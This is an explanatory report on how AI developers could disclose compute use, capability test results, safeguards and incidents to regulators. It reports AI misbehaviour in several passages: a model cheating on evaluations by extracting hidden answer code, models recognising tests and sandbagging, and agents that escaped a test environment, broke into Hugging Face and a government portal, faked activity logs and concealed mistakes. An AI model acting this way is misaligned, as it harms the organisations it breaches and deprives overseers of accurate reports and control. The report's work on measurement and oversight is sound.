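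Dean and Larsen suggest putting the disclosure in the safety framework that California's law requires, then moving it as soon as possible to documents where false statements carry real liability, such as financial reports. They expect that liability to make chief executives and boards check the numbers for their own protection. In the fourth step, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

### How far off a verified figure could be

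Dean and Larsen argue that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under heavy pressure to get round it. They also argue that additional auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. Both conclusions rest on reasoning about a design rather than on trial audits, and the blog version says its writers are "not very confident in any given detail".

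Their summary of the second conclusion doesn't say what the 6% is a share of. It is probably the company's total compute, since every other quantity in the disclosure is a share of that total and an auditor could be wrong about a job in any category. On that reading, a company that reported 20% for capability work might really be using 26%, which is 30% more compute than it reported. If the extra compute lay outside the declared total, the true share would be 26 parts in 106, or 24.5%. If the 6% were a share of the reported figure itself, the true share could be no higher than 21.2%, but that would require a remarkably precise audit of a company trying to mislead the auditor. A regulator should assume the true share could be as high as 26% unless the auditor commits to a tighter limit.

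An error of six percentage points would not hide the difference between the two companies in the table, but it matters much more under a strict cap. A company limited to 15% could use 21%, which is 40% more than allowed, and one limited to 5% could use 11%, more than double its limit.

An auditor can also verify how the declared chips are divided and still miss undeclared ones. Lifland treats checking that the visible compute follows the claimed division as a separate task from checking that there is no hidden compute. In the earlier example, a company with 500,000 chips could declare only 400,000 without contradicting outside estimates. If it accurately reports that 20% of the declared chips, or 80,000, are used for capability research, but also uses the 100,000 undeclared chips for it, the true share is 180,000 out of 500,000, or 36%. To hold the error to 6%, the auditor would therefore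 need a much more accurate chip count than outsiders can make, probably from suppliers' ledgers and site inspections.

Dean and Larsen allow that a company could report a false figure without management deliberately lying. Staff might mislead their own executives, or the company might settle each borderline case in its own favour. Germany's banks show how large the total error from borderline cases can be when a low figure is worth money.

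### Minimum shares and a publication rule

The AI Futures Project had proposed a partial solution to this problem in August. One option would require a company to use a minimum share of its compute, for example 70%, to serve outside customers, and another minimum, for example 25%, for "transparent" safety research. This would leave 5% for capability research. The group would start the safety minimum at about 5% and raise it only if the rule produced useful safety work without much progress in capabilities.

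A conventional minimum on compute for safety research would require a regulator to decide which projects qualified. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be very difficult, because the company knows more about each project than the regulator does and most projects probably mix safety with capability. Under its proposal, auditors would instead check that the company had published the results and code. A company that used this compute for capability research would supply all of it but share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to divert it.

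This is an improvement because it replaces a judgement about purpose with a fact that anyone can check. But publication only weakens the incentive to do capability research. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, though no law required it to. Publication also shares any capability gains with all other developers, including those the rule doesn't cover. The AI Futures Project itself assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the 5% limit would in effect be closer to 10%.

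Companies might also keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the results less informative about the models people actually use. The group would therefore allow exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. Each exception brings back some of the judgement that the rule was designed to avoid, but it is easier for an auditor to decide what a company may withhold than to decide what counts as safety.

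The AI Futures Project would prefer a long-term rule that limits the risk each company creates, once independent assessors can estimate that risk competently. It expects fixed compute shares to slow progress most while AI is still relatively weak, when the extra time is worth less. Fixed shares are also cruder than risk limits, but they need less preparation and are harder for a hostile government to use against one company.

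### Work that fits two categories

Dean and Larsen can't use the publication rule to classify a company's existing work because most of that work is secret. They admit that capability research is hard to define precisely. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say that limiting the activities covered by the definition should slow progress substantially, even if companies reframe their work to avoid the limits. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how the definition applies. Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet these conditions, but they prefer a narrower definition because it would leave companies compute for safety research and because outside access to models spreads both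 power and information about what the models can do.

In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability work than miss work that speeds up AI. They also consider small jobs unimportant however the company labels them, so an auditor can concentrate on the largest jobs. In Dean and Larsen's sample log, a single research job takes 96,000 chip-hours.

However, overcounting would give a company at its cap no reason to prefer a project that improves both capabilities and safety over one that improves only capabilities. The published figure also depends on how auditors classify mixed work. If half of the non-capability research in the "after" column were mixed work, a strict auditor would report 25.5% for capabilities and a lenient one 20%. That gap is almost as large as the 6% error, and it could arise without any dishonesty. If the company listed the disputed compute separately,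 readers could apply either definition.

Training on customer data also makes compute harder to classify. The compute a model uses to answer a customer belongs under serving customers, but if the company later trains on the conversation, the same compute has also produced training data. Dean and Larsen would move that compute to the capability total, even if the company paraphrases the text before training on it. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies from training on customer data or buying AI-generated data from outsiders. The ban is simpler to state but would burden companies more than reclassification. With reclassification, a company might serve a customer in March and decide to use the conversation in June, after it has published the figures for March, so a reporting rule would have to require corrections to earlier disclosures. Where contracts forbid data retention, the auditor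 would also have no transcripts to examine.

### Compute that partners hold

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to developers' models, which they run on their own chips. Epoch AI calls it debatable whether this compute should count as the developer's. The developer earns money from these sales, but less than from its own products, and it may be unable to move the chips to research.

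The two largest independent developers have accounted for these sales differently. Anthropic books all of the revenue, pays for the compute and gives its partner a share of the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. Epoch AI's estimates follow each company's own accounting, so its 2024 compute figures for OpenAI and Anthropic do not cover quite the same thing.

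Whether a developer counts the compute a cloud partner uses to serve its models can change the reported division considerably. Suppose two developers each use 60 units of compute for research and 20 to serve customers directly, while a cloud partner uses another 20 to serve each developer's models. The developer that counts its partner's compute reports 60% for research, while the other reports 75%, although both do the same work. The first would also find it easier to meet a 70% minimum for serving customers. The reporting form should ask for partner-hosted compute on a separate line.

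Despite these differences, financial accounts are a useful check on a disclosure. At Anthropic, training, research and internal use took at least 66% of compute spending in the first half of 2026. If the company had reported that capability research took 20% of its chip-hours in the same period, it would have had to explain what the rest of that spending was for. Most of it might have gone to safety research or to staff using Claude for office work, but an auditor would know to ask about it. The accounts can't show exactly how much compute went to capability research, because they record money rather than chip-hours and don't separate safety research from capability research. Anthropic also doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

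### Recomputing samples of the work

Auditors who rely on a company's logs need some assurance that nobody has altered them. Engineers have proposed getting this assurance from the hardware. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how a company could prove what its chips did without revealing its secrets.

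Devices on the network cables between servers would capture the data passing through and calculate a hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the data. The inspector would receive only the hashes, while the company kept the data. Later, the inspector would pick some of the hashes at random. The company would feed the matching data into an isolated computer, which would check it against the hashes, repeat the servers' calculation and report only what both sides had agreed to disclose. If the repeated calculation gave a different result, the inspector would investigate.

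Random checks can deter cheating even if they cover few jobs. If 1% of the recorded jobs were false, 300 checks would find at least one of them 95% of the time. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the expected gain. But these checks cover only recorded jobs, so the system also needs guards, sensors and a full account of the hardware to prevent hidden ones.

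For reports on how a company divides its compute, the main benefit would be reliable evidence of whether chips were training or running a model, and which model it was. Repeating the calculation can't show why somebody ran the model. An AI agent helping with a safety experiment may use the same weights on the same chips as one helping to design a more capable model, so an auditor would still have to examine the project.

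Cankaya also thinks coarse totals, such as the fraction of compute used for training, would not be enough to catch secret AI development. He is writing about agreements between rival states that set rules on which models may run and for what purposes. A domestic regulator who wants to know roughly how a company's effort is changing needs much less detail.

If a company rents its chips, the cloud provider could do some of the checking. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers could probably detect customers who split or modify their jobs to avoid regulation.

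None of this will be ready for the first disclosures. Cankaya has published a design to get criticism of it. He wants engineers to be able to fit the system to existing chips within weeks or months, using parts already on the market, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. His open questions include how the two sides would decide whether a mismatch came from cheating or from a faulty chip, and he says the system needs testing to find out how often false alarms occur. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives a guess of around a year for implementing a related set of measures, including recomputation of models' outputs. A company that started reporting in January 2027 would therefore need an auditor who could inspect its logs, question its staff, and compare the logs and the staff's answers with its suppliers' records.

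## Reporting capability test results

Even a perfect report of a company's compute doesn't establish what its models can do, so somebody has to test them. The tester makes many choices, most of which can change the result.

The tester first picks the tasks, such as finding flaws in software. A language model only produces text, so the tester usually connects it to a program, called a harness or scaffold, that gives it instructions, lets it run commands and keeps track of what has happened so far. The tester then decides how many attempts the model gets and how much text, time or money it can use on each. A program, another model or a person scores the attempts. If the result is meant to guide a decision, somebody then has to turn a score like 70% into a judgement, such as whether the model has reached the "High" or "Critical" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy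 on dangerous capabilities.

The number of attempts alone can greatly change a test result. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent try has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. The 20% figure is right for someone who needs a correct answer immediately, but overseers should be more interested in the 89% figure because it applies to an attacker who can keep trying until something works.

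### What a time horizon is

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the best-known capability figure that is not a simple percentage. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. This is the person's working time, not how long o3 could work alone, since models usually finish much faster than people do.

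METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation produces its time-horizon figures. It pays professionals to do the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of their successful attempts. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates. Its staff choose a harness by trying the model on a small practice set, then run the model six times on each task in a larger set. Software and people look for cheating, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score of a suspicious run. The process takes at least one or two weeks.

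METR then fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is 50%), and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/β). If β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a "ten-hour" horizon would be 80% reliable only on tasks of about one hour.

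### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

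| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

A simplified example shows how a scoring rule can matter this much. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at ten-hour tasks, solving 40 properly, failing 40 and cheating on 20. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 60% if cheating counts as success. With β at 0.6, the corresponding time horizons are 5.1, 10 and 19.7 hours. The scoring rule affects only a fifth of the attempts, but the highest horizon is almost four times the lowest. GPT-5.6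 Sol's results were even more sensitive to the rule, partly because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks.

None of the three rules is obviously correct. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for software engineering it didn't do. And an overseer worried about hacking might consider the ability to break out of a test's restrictions more important than the task itself.

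METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

If a form had only one box for "capability", the entry would probably have been 11.3 hours, because that was the result of the standard method. The regulator could not have known that the figure depended on how METR treated cheating, that METR didn't trust it, or that METR based its conclusion about danger on something else.

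### Other sources of error in the time horizon

Time horizons are imprecise even when the model doesn't cheat. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the main sources of error. Its main example was Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. The largest source of error was the selection of tasks, which often made the true value uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Fixing a statistical mistake had just lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and fitting other reasonable curves to the data would have lowered them by up to 35%.

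Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when measured only on the tasks that METR keeps private. METR suspected that a few tasks of a kind the model was good at had caused the difference. Training on the public tasks could also explain it, but Anthropic said the model had not trained on them.

Better results can also lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% earlier.

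The curve is fitted to few long tasks. The current set has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original set had 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models of 2025 fell. METR now warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

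These errors matter less for tracking the pace of AI progress. If horizons grow from minutes to many hours over a few years, a twofold error hardly changes the growth rate. Writing for METR (2026), one of the time horizon paper's main authors considers the long-run trend the important result and sees little point in asking whether one model is 10 or 20% ahead of another. But a regulator deciding whether a particular model is safe to release would rely on the kind of comparison he thinks the method can't support.

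### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The harness can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, published scores for the model of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

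With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long. It also cost less to run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts, also affected the score, which ranged from 17.5% at "low" to 62.7% at "max" with the Standard harness.

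OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise long histories. OpenAI argued that tests should use these settings because its products do. ARC Prize wants a common harness to compare different companies' models fairly, and now publishes both results with labels.

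An overseer comparing results across companies or years needs tests run with the same set-up each time. But to judge how dangerous a model could be, an overseer needs the best result from any set-up that a user could realistically build, because a malicious user has no reason to choose a worse one.

If the form had room for only one score, OpenAI would presumably have entered 99.9%, the ARC-AGI-3 score in its launch announcement. If the form for GPT-5.6 Sol had contained its official score of 7.8%, the regulator would have seen an almost thirteenfold increase between the two models, but the increase was eightfold when both used the Standard harness. Journalists made this mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison between 99.9% and 7.8% spread widely and that TNW had published it too.

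### Faulty tests

Sometimes the test itself is wrong. SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability. Its 500 tasks come from real open-source projects. The model receives a description of a problem and has to change the code. Hidden software tests then check whether the change works. Engineers had reviewed every task before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress, OpenAI's engineers examined 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 tries. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults. The most common fault was a hidden test that required a detail missing from the task description.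 One test required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to the highest meaningful score.

The audit also found that models had seen some of the answers during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them had hidden tests that required a particular detail, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled this detail from the project's release notes. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID number, reproduced parts of the description and of the original programmer's solution word for word. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked had memorized at least some tasks. This can happen without any cheating, because the tasks come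 from public code, which companies use for training.

OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but retracted that recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while a separate group of engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

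The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, the model with that score must have passed many of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass, and the model may have guessed or remembered the answers to others. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

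A test can also become too easy. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100% on a test called ExploitBench. A score of 100% shows that the model is at least as capable as the test can measure, and the next model can't score any higher.

A law that names a particular benchmark will therefore soon require developers to report a useless number. A better law would name the capability, such as finding flaws in software, and let the regulator replace the test. If developers run the old and new tests on the same model each time the test changes, the regulator can still follow the trend.

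### Do developers misstate their scores?

There is some evidence that developers report their scores accurately. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, on eight models, each from a different developer, and compared the published scores with its own.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% |
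| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% |

None of the eight scores differed from Epoch AI's by a statistically significant amount. Mistral's came from a third party whose result the company endorsed, and the other seven were on average about one percentage point higher than Epoch AI's. No developer seems to have invented a result, but the test has so few questions that one could have exaggerated its score by roughly four to six points without standing out.

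The comparison covers only one benchmark and one model from each developer. More importantly, the developers had released all of these models, so they knew that anyone could check their reported scores. They were in the same position as the Danish taxpayers whose employers also reported their wages. Epoch AI's results are therefore weak evidence of how honestly developers report tests on models that nobody else can use.

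Developers' incentives also differ between tests. A developer wants high scores in science and programming because they attract customers, but it would rather have low scores on tests of hacking or biological weapons, where high scores could bring restrictions. It could get low scores without reporting anything false by using a basic harness, allowing few attempts or not trying very hard to bring out the model's abilities.

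A developer can also choose which results to report. If a model solves 380 of 500 tasks, its score is 76%. If the developer drops 20 of the tasks the model failed, perhaps because they wouldn't run properly on the developer's computers, the score becomes 79%. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who doesn't know about the missing tasks will compare the 79% with other companies' results on all 500.

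Leaving out models has a similar effect on reported trends. Anthropic uses an index of test results to track how fast its models are improving. In the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, it reported that progress had become 1.7 times as fast as before. METR, which had access to the company's internal data, estimated 1.9 and explained that it had included models Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The difference is small compared with METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But an overseer who sees only released models will usually learn about a change in pace late.

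### Models that recognise tests

Relying on a test result also means assuming that the model behaves the same way outside the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked them which were which. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means roughly that a model shown one transcript of each kind would pick out the test 89% of the time. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

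These models were asked directly whether they were being tested, so the results do not show that a model considers this without prompting, or that it acts differently when it does. Research on whether models act differently is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which researchers trained a model to behave differently during tests, and another which found that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports experiments on 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

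If a model recognises a test, the results could be wrong in either direction. The model might behave unusually well, or it might misbehave because it believes nothing in the test is real. It might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that testers could not reliably distinguish sandbagging models from honest ones.

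Low scores deserve more suspicion than high ones in tests of whether a model is dangerous. If a model writes a working attack on a piece of software without copying it, it has that ability. A failure could mean that the model lacks the ability, that the tester used a poor harness, or that the model didn't try.

A tester can also decide that a result shouldn't be reported as a score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment (roughly, how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the test. Reporting forms should allow an entry of "no assessment", because a developer who is required to give a number will probably give one even when the test doesn't support it.

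### From a score to a judgement

A test score alone can't show whether a model is too dangerous to release. Someone has to judge how the test's tasks relate to harm in the world, and test results can differ greatly from results in real use. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared benchmark-based estimates of 80% time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete with 80% reliability, with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers' use of AI. In that work, AI was 80% reliable for tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments, and about nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

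Two weaknesses make the comparison less damning. Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolated from an index of other tests. METR also times people who are new to a task, whereas a company's own researchers know their code and work faster, by up to ten times in Naam's estimate. Even a tenfold difference would leave a three- to fourfold gap, probably because real work is messier than a test with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

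People who agree on a figure can still disagree about the threshold. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Naam describes as the point where AI doubles the company's pace. METR's best estimate in November 2026 was that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from her reading of the report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The range is wide enough that a developer could defend the opposite conclusion if it preferred that one.

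Developers should therefore report their judgement separately from the scores. They should quote the threshold, list the evidence they relied on and explain what result would have changed their conclusion. With that information, a regulator would have known that the "not Critical" finding for GPT-5.6 Sol did not depend on the time horizon.

### What makes a result rerunnable

Capability scores are worth reporting despite the many ways they can go wrong, because a regulator can't tell whether a model can break into computer systems unless someone has tested the model on that task.

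Capability test results are also easier to check than training compute, because anyone with access to the model can rerun the tests. Repeating the training run of the hypothetical model described earlier, with 50,000 chips for 28 days, would cost about $67 million at $2 per chip-hour, and it still wouldn't prove how many chips the developer used the first time. ARC Prize's most expensive listed test of GPT-6 Astra cost about $50,000. A score remains checkable for as long as somebody keeps the model, but before release, a rerun requires the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access, and the choice of who runs it matters too.

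That works only if the report describes the original test in enough detail to repeat it.

| What the developer should report | What to include | Example of why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, its safeguards and its reasoning setting | GPT-6 Astra's Standard score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7% depending on reasoning effort |
| Test set-up | Harness, tools, prompts and settings | A different harness raised Astra's best score to 99.9% |
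| Budget | Limits on text, time and money for each attempt | A model that runs out of budget looks less capable than it is |
| Number of attempts | How many, and how the tester combined them | A 20% chance in one try becomes 89% in ten |
| Raw results | The transcript and outcome of every attempt, with the scoring rules | GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours |
| Tests omitted | Every task or test that the developer left out, with the reason | Dropping 20 failed tasks turns 76% into 79% |

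The developer should also have to keep the tested version for several years. Companies replace their models every few months, and a regulator that wants to rerun a test after an incident may find that the model no longer exists. A rerun won't give exactly the same score, since models don't answer the same way every time. The regulator can use the number of attempts and the raw results to estimate how much difference to expect from chance.

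Raw results are the most valuable item to report because, like an itemised compute report, they let the regulator do its own analysis. It can apply its own rule on cheating, leave out tasks that later turn out to be faulty, or compare this year's model with last year's on the tasks they have in common. The developer should usually send raw results to the regulator without publishing them, because a published task and its solution may end up in the next model's training data. The developer can still publish the scores and describe how it got them.

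The last row of the table is the hardest to enforce, since an outsider can't tell when a developer leaves a test out of the report. The job logs that Dean and Larsen proposed for tracking compute could help. Running a test uses chips, so it should leave an entry in the log, which an auditor could compare with the tests listed in the report.

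## Reporting safety measures and incidents

Capability tests show what a model could do if somebody misused it or it misbehaved. An overseer also needs to know what the developer does to prevent this and how often prevention fails. People usually call figures on this subject "safety metrics", but the term covers four things: tests of how a model behaves, the coverage of safeguards, spending on safety, and incidents.

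### Behaviour tests, safeguards and spending

Behaviour tests measure how often a model does something its developer doesn't want, such as lying about its work. Anyone with access to the model can rerun them, so they are about as verifiable as capability scores. They are less valid, because the overseer wants to know how the model behaves when nobody is testing it, and models can often recognise a test. The tests also change. On 22 September 2026, less than three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) noted in the model's system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) that it had updated some of its alignment tests. It put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Anyone comparing Astra with its successor will have to check which version of a test each score comes from.

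Coverage is the share of activity that a safeguard applies to, such as the share of AI agents' work inside the company that a monitoring system checks. An auditor with access to the company's job log and the monitor's log can verify coverage fairly well by comparing the two. But coverage doesn't show whether the monitor works. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) mentions a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. A monitor with those weaknesses could still have 100% coverage.

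Average coverage can also hide a gap where the danger is greatest, because a company could apply a safeguard to 99% of its agents' work and exempt the most dangerous 1%. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) explains that OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block risky hacking in its products, because the test was meant to measure what the models could do. Developers should therefore report coverage separately for training, testing and everyday use, and list the exemptions.

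Developers can easily report what they spend on safety, but an overseer learns little from the figure, because a high one can come from a careful company or from one responding to a failure. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that a "low double-digit percentage" of the company's compute now went to improving alignment, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. An auditor could check that against job logs, once everybody agreed on what counts as alignment work. But OpenAI was also spending more than $500,000 a day to search old records for misbehaviour by its agents, which is safety spending prompted by something having gone wrong.

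Incidents are the most valid of the four because they are actual failures. But reporting them as a count is badly misleading.

### Why the count misleads

Suppose a developer's agents cause 100 incidents in one quarter and the developer detects 20% of them. In the next quarter, it improves its monitoring.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that occurred | 100 | 80 |
| Share detected | 20% | 70% |
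| Incidents reported | 20 | 56 |

The number of reported incidents nearly triples while the true number falls by a fifth. An overseer who saw only the reported number would conclude that the company was getting more dangerous, and might penalise it for looking harder for incidents.

In 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing its agents' past activity. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. A chart of incidents by notification date would show a surge that autumn, though some of the events were months old and OpenAI found them because it had started searching.

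A company can reduce its incident count to zero by not monitoring at all, which also costs less. A rule that penalized companies based on the raw count would reward this.

### What to report with the count

The reported number is the product of four quantities:

R = V × r × c × s

Here V is the volume of activity, r is the number of incidents per unit of activity, c is the share of activity the company monitors, and s is the share of incidents in the monitored activity that the monitor catches. The overseer mostly wants to know r, and can only work it out if the company reports V, c and s.

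Task volume matters because the number of incidents can change with the amount of work agents do. Suppose agents had 100 incidents in 10 million tasks in the first quarter and 80 in 16 million tasks in the second. The number of incidents fell by 20%, but the rate halved, from 10 per million tasks to 5. The total is still worth knowing because a lower rate doesn't make each incident any less serious for the people it affects.

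Detection depends on how much activity the company monitors (coverage) and what share of the incidents in that activity its monitor catches (the catch rate). If coverage was 25% in the first quarter and 87.5% in the second, and the catch rate was 80% in both, the company detected 20% and then 70% of all incidents, as in the table. The company can calculate coverage from its logs, but it has to estimate the catch rate, for example by staging incidents and counting how many the monitor catches. If it stages 50 and the monitor catches 40, the best estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 67% and 89%. The 56 incidents reported in the second quarter would then imply a total of between 72 and 96.

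The trend is more reliable than either total. Dividing the reports by coverage gives 80 for the first quarter and 64 for the second, a fall of a fifth. If the company used the same monitor throughout, the unknown catch rate affects both figures equally, so the fall is right whatever the rate was (apart from chance, which matters with counts this small). If the company changed its monitor between the quarters, the two figures are not comparable. The company therefore has to report which detection method it used and when that method changed.

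These estimates assume that incidents are as common in unmonitored activity as in monitored activity, which is doubtful if the company monitors its riskiest work first. They also assume that the monitor catches real incidents as readily as staged ones, but real agents may hide what they are doing. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that METR found the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had faked parts of their activity logs.

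The method also determines which kinds of incident developers find. In January 2026, OpenAI described on its alignment blog how AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood worsened, then check whether misaligned behaviour by the model caused it. This should be good at finding behaviour that annoys people, but it will tend to miss mistakes that the model hides well enough to keep the user happy. The cases OpenAI disclosed in September included hidden mistakes.

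Finally, the report needs some measure of severity. Fifty-six incidents could mean 56 agents that shared files without permission, or 55 such agents and one that broke into a government agency. OpenAI's new disclosure process, announced in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026), sorts cases by how much investigation they need, which helps investigators but doesn't measure harm. For each incident, developers could instead report whether the agent reached anyone else's systems, obtained non-public data or concealed its actions, and how long the company took to stop it. Arnold and Llerena would add what instructions and incentives the agent had, and whether the company had seen similar behaviour before. They note that existing laws require little more than a date and a brief summary.

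Each entry also needs the date of the incident and the date of its discovery. If an incident from March is discovered in September, the company should revise its March figures to include it.

OpenAI warned that the six reports it published with its framework did not show how often its models misbehave, and NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* adds that the company did not present them as a full list. Reports like these are useful for learning what can go wrong, but a regulator can't use them to tell whether the models' behavior is improving.

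### Incidents that somebody else can see

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent retrieved non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. After OpenAI emailed the agency about the incident, security staff checked the agency's own logs for anything the agent had done that the email left out, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI did not control those logs, so they could have contradicted its account.

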